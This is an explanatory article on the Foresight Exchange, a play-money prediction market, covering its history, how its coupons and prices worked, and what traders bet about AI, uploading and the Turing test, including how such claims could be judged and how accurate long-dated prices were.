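# Claims about AI, the Turing test and uploading on the Foresight Exchange

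## What was the Foresight Exchange, and how did betting on it work?

The Foresight Exchange (FX) was a web-based betting market where people bet play money on statements about the future. It opened in September 1994 as Idea Futures. Players traded on whether cold fusion would work, whether a woman would become president of the United States before 2014, and a couple of hundred other things. Each statement, called a claim, had a deadline for judgment, and its trading price served as the market's estimate of the probability that it would come true.

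Some claims were about artificial intelligence, such as whether a machine would pass the Turing test, in which human judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. Players also bet on uploading, which means making a working copy of a particular brain in a computer by reading out its structure. These claims often had deadlines many years away.

A group of friends in Calgary, Canada, built the exchange from a proposal by Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist at George Mason University.

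### Hanson's proposal

Hanson came to the idea in 1988. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, the catalogue text for an Austrian prize that the site won in 1995, he had left graduate study at Chicago in 1984 to join a group of technologists who wanted to improve public argument through hypertext. They wanted readers of any published work to be able to find all the criticism of it easily. Just as the project was getting its funding, Hanson began to doubt that its backers had thought it through, and he looked for another way to help society sort good ideas from bad.

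Hanson presented the result to a wider readership in the magazine *Extropy*, in an article usually dated to 1992. In *Idea Futures*, he wrote that most people cannot research a technical dispute, so they defer to newspapers, academic journals and government agencies. He complained that people in these institutions gain by sounding more confident than they are and by holding currently popular views, while those who later prove correct often get nothing for it.

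Hanson based his remedy on two observations. People who initially disagree about a specific question tend to converge once enough evidence has come in, and a futures market turns guesses about a later price into a price today. A trader who expects corn to cost more in nine months buys corn futures now, which pushes the futures price up. Hanson therefore proposed letting people trade a coupon that pays $1 if a claim comes true and nothing otherwise. If a coupon reading "$1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020" sells for 23 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 23%. Anyone who thinks that figure is wrong can buy or sell, and whoever turns out right takes money from whoever turns out wrong. He told a reporter in 1995 that he wanted a fair way to "reward people who are good predictors and discourage people who are lousy predictors".

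In the article's fictional example, a professor will not listen to a graduate student's theory about neutrinos. The student bets on the theory, buying some coupons for as little as one cent, and sells out at 98 cents after experiments confirm it, making a profit of $700,000 on $20,000. Another professor gets the credit for the discovery, and the student never gets an academic post. Hanson's point was that the student was still paid for being right early.

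Hanson listed dozens of possible objections, including that the markets would be too thin, that scientific questions resolve too slowly and that people would word claims badly. He also designed some remedies. Stakes would be invested in bonds or shares, so that a bettor who waited twenty years would still earn an ordinary return. A sponsor could fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and moves its price a step after each trade. Judges would receive a fee and could postpone a verdict if there was not yet enough evidence.

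### The Extropians and the Calgary group

*Extropy* was the magazine of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. The philosopher Max More helped found the movement, which also ran a busy mailing list. Extropians expected science to let people live indefinitely, and they had a personal interest in uploading because a mind copied into a computer might outlast its body. The magazine listed "artificial intelligence (AI) and uploading" as a single topic, alongside cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and free markets. Hanson opened his article by asking whether uploading would be possible, and if so when, and when AIs would be competing for his readers' jobs. He thought that the press and the universities treated such subjects poorly, and he appealed to *Extropy* readers to help build the market because he expected hardly anyone else to do so.

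In 1994 one of those readers, David McFadzean, took the article to a bar. He belonged to the BioSimulation group, which met every week at the University of Calgary's graduate club to talk about genetic algorithms, artificial life and neural networks. The other members were Sean Morgan, Mark James, Ken Kittlitz, Duane Hewitt and Mark Hammel. McFadzean and Kittlitz were long-standing subscribers to *Extropy* and members of the Extropians' mailing list, and Morgan read the list without posting. The group first planned to play Hanson's game on paper, then decided to put it on the World Wide Web, a new technology they wanted an excuse to learn.

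Morgan and James wrote the software at the Alberta Research Council, where they worked, though the project was not an official one. Morgan designed the system and wrote code that ran, more or less; James made it efficient and hunted down the bugs. McFadzean ran mailing lists on which players argued over the wording of claims before posting them. Hanson, in California, sent the code of an email version he had never finished. Morgan told him on 31 July that work had begun, and by 15 August a test version was running. On 23 September 1994 the group announced the game to the Extropians' list. (Midas Oracle's *HISTORY*, a timeline of prediction markets, puts the founding a day earlier and names a Greg James among the founders in place of Hammel.)

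About 30 people had joined after a month, and by 11 April 1995 there were over 600 members. Ars Electronica describes this as a doubling about once a month, but those two figures imply a doubling roughly every six weeks. In late July, Arar (1995), in *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry*, reported about 1,200 participants. Growth then slowed. In November, the trade magazine Risk reported 1,500 traders in *Idea futures invade Net* (1995). Hanson gave a figure of over 1,500 in *Idea Futures*, a web page first put up in June 1996 with the same title as his article. At least some of these figures count registrations, so the number of people trading in a given week may have been much smaller.

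People outside the Extropians soon heard about the game, partly because the organisers had the software post current odds to Usenet groups on related subjects. For instance, it posted odds on the O.J. Simpson trial to a group about Simpson. But the founders and the first people to hear of the game came largely from a circle with strong hopes for AI and uploading.

### The company, the new name and the Foresight Institute

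The group tried to make a business of the exchange. Hewitt told Arar in July 1995 that they were forming a company and considering corporate sponsors or letting players pay for a larger allowance of play money. They also thought about running a real-money market in the Caribbean, out of reach of North American gambling law. Kittlitz later told Midas Oracle that they were put off by the prospect of never being able to go home to see family and friends. By his account, the attempt "quickly revealed our lack of business experience". The developers' company, Ideosphere, passed to a firm called Kumo Software, and Hanson's web page describes it as apparently defunct.

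In August 1999 Kittlitz told the Extropians' list that the commercial plans had not worked out and that the software had "eventually" become the Foresight Exchange (*Status of Idea Futures Project*, 1999). He signed the message as the exchange's administrator. The name therefore changed sometime between November 1995, when Risk was still sending readers to an "idea futures market" at the Alberta Research Council's address, and August 1999. Volunteers kept the exchange going after the company ended, and by 2005 Kittlitz had made its code free to download.

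Because of the new name, reference works still sometimes credit the exchange to the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson co-founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology. The Institute did not create it, though it did start its own real-money market in 1999, five years after the Calgary site opened. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associate's Gathering* (2000) traces that market to the previous year's meeting of the Institute's supporters. In 2001 Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science* congratulated "all at FX" on a favourable study in the journal *Science*, then pointed readers who wanted to play for real money to the Institute's own market, which suggests that the Institute saw FX as a separate organisation. The confusion is understandable, because the Institute ran its market on the Calgary software,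 with Hanson and Kittlitz on hand to help, and Hanson had published an early version of his proposal in the Institute's newsletter in 1990.

### Coupons, prices and scores

Anyone could join by giving a real name, a telephone number and a working email address. Each player received $50 a week in play money. Programs could play too. *Idea Futures meme spreads* (2003) notes that Markybot, a robot trader belonging to a friend of the author, was still playing eight years after the author tried the game in 1995.

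Players could also write claims, which Hanson believed no earlier web betting game had allowed. Posting a claim cost $50, a full week's allowance, to stop people from swamping the site. The organisers refused sports claims because they wanted the site to be mainly about science and technology. Each claim had a short ticker symbol, a deadline after which a judge would rule on it, and a page setting out its exact terms. The terms could make a claim a good deal less likely to come true than its title suggested. "Human Clone before 2005", for example, required the clone to live to the age of one.

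Every claim had two kinds of coupon. A YES coupon paid 1 if the judge ruled the claim true and 0 if false, and a NO coupon paid the reverse. One of each therefore always paid exactly 1 in total, which links their prices. O'Connor (2003), in *Foresight Exchange*, explained that if YES costs 0.20, NO costs one minus that, or 0.80. In a market of Hanson's type, according to Bell (2002) in *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future*, a bank issues coupons by selling a matched pair for $1. The bank runs no risk because it will have to redeem only one of the two. The buyer keeps the coupon he believes in and sells the other to someone who disagrees.

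The site listed three prices for each claim: the bid, which was the highest offer for a YES coupon; the ask, which was the lowest price at which anyone would sell one; and the price of the last sale. In July 1995 the claim that Roman Catholic priests would be free to marry by 2005 had a bid of 18 cents, an ask of 23 and a last sale at 20. A player who wanted a YES coupon at once paid 23 cents, while a more patient player could offer 19 and wait. A player who wanted NO at once paid 82 cents, one dollar minus the bid. Buying YES at 23 and selling straight back at 18 lost five cents, so small disagreements with the market were not worth acting on. Kittlitz told Midas Oracle that in a market of this design the gap between bid and ask "can be enormous" and trading very thin, and that this was often the case on FX. The automated market maker in Hanson's proposal would have helped, but *ideafutures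 Project Page* (2005) shows that Kittlitz still had one on his list of things to add.

Some claims paid on a sliding scale instead of all or nothing. A coupon on the opening weekend of the film *Waterworld* paid 2 cents for every $1 million in ticket sales, up to a maximum of $1 at $50 million. It traded in the mid-50-cent range shortly before the film opened, so the players expected sales of around $27 million. The price of a claim like this is a forecast of an amount, not a probability.

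Suppose YES coupons for an ordinary yes-or-no claim are selling at $0.20 each, and a player thinks the true chance is 35%. She buys 100 of them for $20. Someone who doubts the claim has bought the matching 100 NO coupons for $80.

| | Pays now | Receives if the claim is true | Receives if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of 100 YES coupons at 0.20 | $20 | $100 (gains $80) | $0 (loses $20) |
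| Buyer of 100 NO coupons at 0.80 | $80 | $0 (loses $80) | $100 (gains $20) |

By her own estimate, she has a 35% chance of gaining $80 and a 65% chance of losing $20. Her expected profit is 0.35 × 80 − 0.65 × 20 = $15, or 15 cents a coupon, which is her probability minus the price. If the doubter puts the chance at 10%, he also expects a profit, of 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 80 = $10. Their estimates cannot both be right, and one of them will lose money to the other when the claim is judged.

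She has a reason to keep buying as long as coupons are on offer below 0.35. Her buying uses up the lowest offers and pushes the price towards her own estimate, which is how the price comes to reflect players' opinions. Her play money limits how far she can move it, so a player who has more, or is willing to risk more, moves the price further.

The exchange ranked players by a score, which was their net worth divided by all the money they had been given to play with. Someone who collected the allowance and never traded would score exactly 1. If the buyer in the example has been given $500 and has broken even on everything else, a true verdict raises her score to 580/500, or 1.16, and a false one lowers it to 480/500, or 0.96. Hanson's score in July 1995 was just above 1.

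She can also sell before the verdict, because prices moved with the news. Johnson reported in *A real marketplace of ideas* (1995) that a claim that Tony Blair would be Britain's next prime minister fell from 70 cents to 50 within days when John Major called a leadership contest in his own party. If good news takes her claim from 0.20 to a bid of 0.30, she can sell her 100 coupons for $30, a profit of $10, even if the deadline is decades away.

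## What did traders bet on about AI, the Turing test and uploading, and at what prices?

No FX claim on machine intelligence, the Turing test, uploading, computer chess, Go or machine translation has turned up with its ticker, exact wording, deadline and price. The few relevant prices found come from the Foresight Institute's real-money market in 1999 and 2000. Traders there put the chance that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload at 52–55%, and the chance of an upload before 2030 at between 20% and 60%.

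### The missing FX prices

According to Ars Electronica, players could post their own claims by 6 October 1994, less than two weeks after the game opened. By July 1995 Arar counted about 150 claims on the site, and *A real marketplace of ideas* put the number at more than 200.

Reporters who visited the site mostly quoted prices on politics and popular culture. In July 1995 traders gave Quebec a 9% chance of voting to separate, and a coupon on Bill Clinton's re-election had a bid of 36 cents and an ask of 42. On science, they gave cold fusion a 15% chance of being proven and an AIDS vaccine a 30% chance of arriving by 2000. Akst (1996), in *The Futures Look Bright for Internet Market Sites*, found "alien abductions proven true" last trading at 5 cents. Players also bet on whether there would be a real-money version of the game, and that coupon cost 81 cents in July 1995.

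These three articles give prices for only twelve claims, so the absence of AI from the list is weak evidence that the exchange had few claims about it. If ten of 200 claims had been about AI or uploading, twelve claims picked at random would miss all ten about half the time. Rather than picking at random, reporters wanted claims that their readers would recognise from that week's news, and a claim due decades later would seldom qualify.

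The exchange's own members may have written more about AI. *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson's list of writing on idea futures, includes "Idea Futures on the Web", a three-page article by Hewitt in *Extropy* no. 16 (1995), and Kittlitz's "Experiences with the Foresight Exchange", which *Extropy Online* published in July 1999. Both men wrote for readers interested in AI and uploading, so their articles are better places to look for such claims than a newspaper.

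Usenet may hold a fuller record of prices. Automatic postings of odds to newsgroups began on 25 November 1994. If the software handled AI claims as it handled the Simpson trial, it would have sent the AI newsgroups a series of dated prices showing how each claim moved. The reasons for a move are more likely to be in the exchange's mailing lists. Arar mentions separate lists for computer-related, scientific and miscellaneous claims, and Hewitt told her that these lists had kept the organisers up to date. Hewitt also thought that current events heavily influenced prices. He said the market might not be "the greatest predictor", "but it's great at responding to things".

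The Extropians' mailing list may well contain odds on AI, since the founders first announced the game there. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announces a new interface that makes the old messages easier to search. They were previously available as an awkward index and a bulk download.

Old copies of the exchange's web pages could also help, but Kittlitz noted on the software's project page that its price charts did not show the first trade in a claim. This hardly matters for a claim with hundreds of trades, but a claim with only one would have had an empty chart.

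### The Foresight Institute's claims

*Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (Foresight Institute, 2000) gives the prices from the Institute's market. Only Senior Associates, a class of the Institute's supporters, could trade. They added $1,300 to the market that year, spread across all its claims. Two new claims came out of a Friday evening discussion of uploading and AI at the gathering. Hanson's claim about economic growth had been trading since 1999.

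| Ticker | What the claim says | Deadline | Bid and ask after the 1999 gathering | Bid and ask in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI1upl | The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload | None given | Not yet trading | 52–55 |
| upld30 | An upload will happen before 2030 | 2030 | Not yet trading | 20–60 |
| 5yWPx2 | World product doubles between 2025 and 2030 | 2030 | 30–38 | 25–50 |

The prices are in cents for a coupon that pays a dollar. AI1upl and upld30 have only one quotation each, so these figures don't show whether their prices later rose or fell.

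AI1upl compares uploading with the other route to machine intelligence, in which engineers write a program without copying anyone. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already considered what would happen if people learned to copy themselves into computers, by modeling small units of the brain, before they learned to build human-level AI. He expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads, which could copy themselves quickly and cheaply. This would push wages down even as total wealth rose. The Institute's article does not say whether Hanson proposed AI1upl himself.

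Hanson is credited with the claim 5yWPx2, which would pay only if the world economy doubled between 2025 and 2030. He took the economy's doubling time to be about 15 years (growth of about 4.7% a year), and suggested that a fall to five years (about 14.9% a year) would signal a fundamental change. In 2000 at least one trader was willing to pay 25 cents on the dollar for a coupon on the claim. The traders were supporters of an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, so they probably expected more from technology than most economists would have.

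5yWPx2 is only loosely a claim about AI. A trader who accepted Hanson's scenario might expect uploads to speed up growth, and so connect 5yWPx2 with upld30. But either claim could come true without the other. The growth claim, 5yWPx2, does not specify a cause, so a boom from nanotechnology would count, and an upload made in 2029 would come too late to do much for growth by 2030.

### What the gap between bid and ask shows

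A YES and a NO coupon together always pay 100 cents, so asking 60 for YES amounts to offering 40 for NO. On upld30, the highest offers were 20 cents for YES, a bet that an upload would happen, and 40 for NO. That made 60 cents for a pair that cost 100, so no trade could happen until someone offered more. On AI1upl, the highest offers were 52 and 45, or 97 cents in all. The gap between bid and ask equals the shortfall from 100, which was 40 cents on upld30 and 3 on AI1upl.

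Foresight Institute told its readers that such a range meant the market believed the realistic odds lay somewhere inside it. This is true only in a weak sense. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of an upload before 2030 is 40%. If she buys YES at 60 cents, she expects to lose 20. If she buys NO, she pays 80 cents for something she thinks is worth 60, and again expects to lose 20. She therefore accepts neither offer. But she could offer 30 cents for YES and expect to make 10 if anyone sold to her. Nobody at the gathering had left such an offer open.

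Traders may have left the 40-cent gap because they had no firm opinion, or because they did not want to tie up money until 2030 for a few cents. Leaving an offer open is also risky, because someone who hears of a breakthrough first can accept the offer before the person who made it hears the news. A trader who rarely checks the market therefore has reason to allow a wide margin. The gap shows that few people were willing to trade near the middle of the range, but it does not show what traders believed. The Institute called the odds on upld30 "indecisive".

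The narrow gap on AI1upl doesn't necessarily mean that traders agreed the chance was a little over one half. It could have come from two people with nearly identical opinions, one person who posted both offers, or many people who disagreed strongly but had already bet all they wanted to. Knowing how many coupons were traded, and between how many people, would help to tell these cases apart, but the Institute's article gives neither figure.

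The change in 5yWPx2 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Its bid fell from 30 to 25 while its ask rose from 38 to 50. The lower bid suggests that traders had become more doubtful, but the midpoint rose from 34 to 37.5, which suggests the opposite. The Institute called the new odds "more conservative" because they reflected less certainty in both directions. That may be right, but the range would also have widened if one or two traders had withdrawn their offers and nobody had replaced them. Technical faults had kept the market out of use for some months after the 1999 gathering, so traders had less than a full year to respond to new information. The Institute reported no news or argument behind the change.

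The later price range for 5yWPx2 contains the whole of the earlier one, so the two ranges are no evidence that the price moved in either direction. Another claim in the same market, that someone would make reliable computing elements using protein synthesis by 2015, clearly fell, from 81–94 cents in 1999 to 50–60 in 2000. In 1999 someone was offering 81 cents for a coupon that anyone could buy for 60 a year later. Either people had changed their minds or different people were trading.

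### Whether the two AI claims fit together

The Institute said its new claims were about "how and when AI will appear". AI1upl is about how, but upld30 gives a date only for uploading, and neither claim covers when any other kind of AI will arrive.

AI1upl has no date in it, so its price is compatible with almost any view of when machine intelligence will come. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a computer intelligence will exist before 2030, and another thinks it will probably take much longer. The table shows how each divides up the possibilities, assuming for simplicity that no upload arrives before 2030 unless it is the first computer intelligence.

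| What comes first, and when | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| An upload, before 2030 | 53% | 20% |
| Another kind of AI, before 2030 | 47% | 0% |
| An upload, in 2030 or later | 0% | 33% |
| Another kind of AI, in 2030 or later | 0% | 47% |
| **Implied value of AI1upl** | **53** | **53** |
| **Implied value of upld30** | **53** | **20** |
| **Chance of any computer intelligence before 2030** | **100%** | **20%** |

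Both forecasters value AI1upl at 53 cents, within its quoted range of 52–55, and their values for upld30, 53 and 20 cents, are within its range of 20–60. Neither could expect to profit by accepting any offer on the market, even though one is certain of machine intelligence before 2030 and the other gives it one chance in five. The two claims are therefore consistent, but only because they constrain each other so little.

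The price of upld30 gives some information about the date of AI, because the terms of AI1upl count an upload as an intelligence in a computer. The chance of a computer intelligence before 2030 therefore cannot be lower than the chance of an upload before 2030. Anyone who thought 20 cents a fair price for upld30 should have been willing to pay at least 20 cents for a claim that any kind of computer intelligence would exist by then.

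The Institute's article mentions no claim that computer intelligence of any kind, including uploads, would arrive by 2030, but trading would have kept the price of such a claim from staying below that of upld30. Suppose it had been on sale at 15 cents while upld30 had a bid of 20. A trader could have bought YES on the new claim for 15 cents and NO on upld30 for 80, spending 95 cents. If no computer intelligence arrived in time, the NO coupon would pay a dollar. If an upload arrived, the YES coupon would pay a dollar. If only some other kind of AI arrived, both would pay. The trader would make at least five cents in every case, and others doing the same would soon have closed the gap. The price of upld30 would not have set an upper limit on the new claim's price, because another kind of AI could arrive before 2030 even if uploading never worked.

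AI1upl can pay out only if some intelligence eventually exists in a computer, so a trader who thinks this will never happen has little reason to hold either coupon to the end. The price is best read as the conditional probability that the first computer intelligence will be an upload, given that one arrives.

The figure also depends on what counts as an intelligence. In its one-line description, the Institute explains how an upload would be made but not how capable a program must be to qualify. A trader who required the full range of human abilities could reasonably have paid 52 cents, while one who counted a strong chess program would have valued AI1upl at close to nothing, since such programs already existed in 2000 and nobody had made them by copying a brain.

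## How were the claims judged, and which never reached a verdict?

No recorded verdict has been found for any FX claim about AI, the Turing test or uploading, nor has a copy of the exchange's judging rules or a date when trading stopped. Of the Foresight Institute's two claims on the subject, upld30 must come true by the end of 2029, and AI1upl has no stated deadline.

### Judging on the exchange

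Risk listed expert opinion, market share, election results and polls as the kinds of evidence that settled claims on FX. Expert opinion leaves a judge much more to decide than an election result does, because the judge has to choose the experts. Most claims about machine intelligence would probably have depended on expert opinion.

According to Ars Electronica, players kept adding detail to claims on the mailing lists after trading had begun. This makes claims easier to judge, but it can also change the value of coupons people already own. For example, a clone born in June 2004 would have fitted the title "Human Clone before 2005" but reached the required age of one after the deadline. If the terms did not say whether the birthday had to fall before 2005, a clarification either way would have moved money from one group of traders to another.

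It is unclear who chose FX's judges, or who replaced a judge who stopped answering email. The closest description is Bell's example of a market in scientific claims, in which the person who writes a claim names an impartial third party to judge it "on its own terms". The claim in this example is that geophysicists will accept a theory about heat waves and earthquakes within twenty years, but the judge is to rule after five. If geophysicists still reject the theory then, the claim is not yet false, and Bell doesn't explain what the judge should do.

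Hanson had worked out a fuller procedure in his *Extropy* article. The graduate student in his story pays a judging group $100 before trading starts to check that his claim is precise enough to judge. Judges could divide the payout between the two sides by percentage, or cancel all bets if they could not agree. They could also promise to spend part of their fee on keeping the price of an "appeals" coupon close to their verdict. Independent judges with a larger budget would settle that coupon much later, so a judge who had ruled badly would lose money to traders who expected a reversal.

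Hanson also proposed an "audit lottery" for claims with stakes too small to pay for a judge. Suppose traders have staked $50 on a claim, judging it costs $100, and the judge may take at most 20% of the stakes, so the stakes need to be $500. The bank gambles the $50 on a one-in-ten chance of winning $500. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody judges the claim. If it wins, the coupons are worth ten times as much and the judge gets paid. On average, traders lose only the judge's fee, so they still have a reason to bet on what they believe.

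The surviving accounts of FX do not mention appeals or lotteries. Judges must have worked out of goodwill, since a fee in play money would not have compensated anyone for organising a Turing test.

### Claims still open

FX was still trading on 31 July 2003, when O'Connor quoted its prices. On 30 August 2005 Kittlitz called it the best-known market running on his software, which he was rewriting in another programming language. No later dated evidence of trading has turned up, nor has any announcement about open claims. If the site closed before a claim's deadline and nobody made other arrangements, that claim's coupons never paid out.

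On FX, players would have lost only their scores, but the Institute's traders had put in real money. The Foresight Institute invested it in a fund that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It is also unclear what later happened to that money. The table includes some of the Institute's nanotechnology claims because their deadlines have passed.

| Claim in the Institute's market | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
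|---|---|---|
| An upload will happen (upld30) | Before 2030 | Not yet due |
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload (AI1upl) | None given | No verdict found |
| Someone will win the Feynman Grand Prize, the Institute's nanotechnology award | 2010, 2015 and 2020 (three claims) | Past the deadline, no verdict found |
| Someone will make reliable computing elements by protein synthesis | 2015 | Past the deadline, no verdict found |

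The prize claims should have been easy to judge, because the Institute decides whether to award the prize. If even these have no recorded verdict, it is more likely that the market lapsed or its records were lost than that a judge found them too difficult.

AI1upl is harder to judge. Engineers made today's language models by training them on text, not by copying a particular brain, so a judge who accepts one as an intelligence has to rule the claim false. Anyone who paid 55 cents for a YES coupon would then lose all of it. That verdict is probably right by the standards most people would have applied in 2000. But a judge who thinks that intelligence requires consciousness, for instance, could leave the claim open indefinitely.

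upld30 is hard to judge because it is unclear what counts as an upload. In its description of AI1upl, the Institute says that an upload is created by "directly reading structure from a particular brain", but does not say that the brain must be human. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer model of a fruit fly's brain based on the wiring of one fly. Traders who had spent the evening discussing uploading and AI almost certainly had people in mind, and a sensible judge would say that a fly does not count, though a trader with YES coupons could argue that the model fits the Institute's wording.

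### Two announced passes of the Turing test

In June 2014, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and, in five-minute typed conversations, convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human.

The pass mark came from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by about 2000 a program would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, pointed out that Turing never made this figure the condition for passing. Turing's sample conversation, which touches on Mr Pickwick and Christmas, was also far beyond what Goostman could manage.

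Aaronson tried the program himself. He asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant. Some readers complained that he had ignored its repeated questions about his job and so had not held a normal conversation. He answered that he was showing how to unmask a robot as quickly as possible.

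This is a good defence, because judges in Turing's test don't have to be polite. But Aaronson knew he was talking to a machine and may have been using an older version of it, so we can't infer from his transcript how many of the Reading judges should have caught it. The transcript does show that simple questions were enough to expose the program, and that the result depended heavily on what the judges chose to ask. Vladimir Veselov, one of Goostman's creators, said that the conditions of the contest had made it simpler.

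The second case is much stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had each participant exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. The 284 participants were students at the University of California San Diego and paid volunteers recruited through a website. A typical conversation had about eight messages.

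A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked as the human half the time. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its conversations when the researchers had instructed it to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, and in 36% without that instruction. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, in 23%, which makes Goostman's 33% look less impressive, although the two contests are not strictly comparable.

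Headlines called this a pass, including Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* Some scholars agree that machines have passed, including the computer scientist and philosopher Bernardo Nunes Gonçalves, according to Arantes (2025) in *Study discusses the relevance of the Turing Test in today’s world*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the bar was artificially low, and that fooling many people for a short time does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. An FX judge who had to go by expert opinion would have found experts on both sides.

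No newer experiment of this kind from 2026 has turned up.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the proceeds going to charity. They tried to settle in advance how the bet would be judged, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours.

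To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kapor wins if no machine has done this by the end of 2029, even if one could have passed but nobody organised the test.

| | Goostman, 2014 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | Kapor–Kurzweil bet |
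|---|---|---|---|
| Length of questioning | 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | 2 hours per candidate |
| Judges | 30 | 284 participants across the whole experiment | 3 |
| Result, or what the bet requires | Fooled 33% | Picked as the human 73% of the time | Fool 2 of 3 judges and match 2 of 3 people in the ranking |

The bet is strict mainly because the interviews are so long. If a machine has a 73% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, its chance of fooling at least two out of three is 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 + 0.73³, or about 82%. At Goostman's 33%, the chance is about 25%. So GPT-4.5 would have had a good chance of meeting the first condition if its success rate had held up for two hours, but we can't know whether it would have from an experiment with five-minute conversations.

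### One event, two verdicts

The wording of FX's own claims on the Turing test is unknown, but an invented claim shows how much a verdict depends on the terms. In the example, a trader pays $40 for 100 YES coupons on "A machine will pass the Turing test before 2026". The claim defines a pass only as judges being unable to tell the machine from a person by text. At the deadline, the claim's judge reads Jones and Bergen's paper. Participants in the study took the machine for the person more often than not, so the judge rules the claim true. The trader receives $100, a profit of $60.

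If the claim had the same title and deadline but used the terms of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, the judge would read the same paper and find no two-hour interviews and no ranking. The judge would rule the claim false, and the trader would lose her $40 even though she was just as right about the technology.

The loose version could also have paid out in June 2014, eleven years before the GPT-4.5 experiment, if the judge had accepted Warwick's announcement. A judge who shared Aaronson's view would have kept the claim open. Hanson's percentage verdicts would have let the judge award half to each side, in which case the trader would have received $50 and made $10.

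Forecasts of the strict version also vary with the wording. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) asks users of a forecasting website about the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. In the latest figure found, which is more than a year old, 524 forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine will pass in time. On the same site, 174 forecasters gave a median date of 11 April 2029 for a machine to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which implies a chance of passing before 2030 not far above one half. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap. The second test could also be harder than the one in the bet, in which case both forecasts could be reasonable.

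## How far can a play-money price on a distant event be trusted?

FX prices were reasonably good guides to claims that settled within a few years, and other play-money markets have since been as accurate as real-money ones on short-term questions. Nobody has shown the same for claims that take decades to settle. Errors in those prices are also hard to correct, because betting against them ties up a trader's stake for so long that it is seldom worthwhile.

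### The Pennock studies

The main evidence on FX's accuracy comes from the researchers David Pennock, Steve Lawrence, Lee Giles and Finn Nielsen. In *The Power of Play* (2000), Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues studied FX alongside the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films and film awards. Economic theories of markets usually assume that traders want money or the things it buys. Players of a game get only entertainment and bragging rights, so it was unclear whether their prices would be informative.

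The researchers compared the past prices of settled claims with how often those claims came true. Roughly one in five of the claims priced around 0.2 came true, according to *The power of play* (2001), NEC Research Institute's press release for the study. About 80% of those priced at 80 cents did, according to Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points*. Forecasters call this match between price and frequency calibration. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by the Foresight Institute, the researchers asked whether FX prices deserved credence and answered "To an extent, yes". Later that year, *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games* (Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues, 2001) went further and called FX prices "reliable indicators of future developments in science and technology".

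The press release omits the number of settled claims and how long before the verdicts the researchers recorded the prices, and both matter. If 50 claims stood at 0.2 and each really had a 20% chance, the share that came true would fall between 14% and 26% only about two times in three. With ten claims, that range would be 7% to 33%. Traders can often see a month before the deadline whether an event will happen, so getting the odds right then is much easier than getting them right ten years earlier.

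Even a large sample would provide little evidence about claims that run for decades. The technical report came out about six years after FX opened, so no claim in it can have traded for much longer than six years.

The few long-dated claims that settle early are also a misleading sample. Suppose FX had listed 100 claims with twenty-year deadlines, all priced at 0.30, and that ten of them will come true, one every two years. The correct price would have been 0.10. After six years, three claims have come true and the other 97 are still open, because a claim that something will happen within twenty years usually can't fail before the deadline. A researcher who looks only at settled claims finds three priced at 0.30, all of them true, and wrongly concludes that the price was too low.

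Calibration is also averaged over many subjects, so claims priced at 0.2 could come true one time in five overall even if political claims came true more often and technological ones hardly ever did.

### Three claims that were still open

NEC's press release also quoted FX's prices in February 2001 on three claims that nobody could yet judge. No FX verdict on any of them has been found, but none of the three events happened by its deadline.

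| Claim | Price | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists confirm the Higgs boson by 2005 | 77% | Discovery announced in July 2012 | 0.593 |
| HIV is curable by 2005 | 14% | No cure by then | 0.020 |
| A moon base exists by 2025 | 50% | No base by then | 0.250 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.288** |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the price and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. FX's mean of 0.29 is slightly worse than the 0.25 you would get by answering 50% every time.

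The Higgs claim was off by years. Crampton (2012), in *The one man who isn’t happy to see the Higgs boson*, reported that Stephen Hawking had lost a $100 bet because of the announcement from CERN, the European physics laboratory. The moon base is still a plan. In October 2026, ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026) described NASA hurrying to build one, and Beckinger (2026), in *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*, described work on the landers that would return astronauts to the surface.

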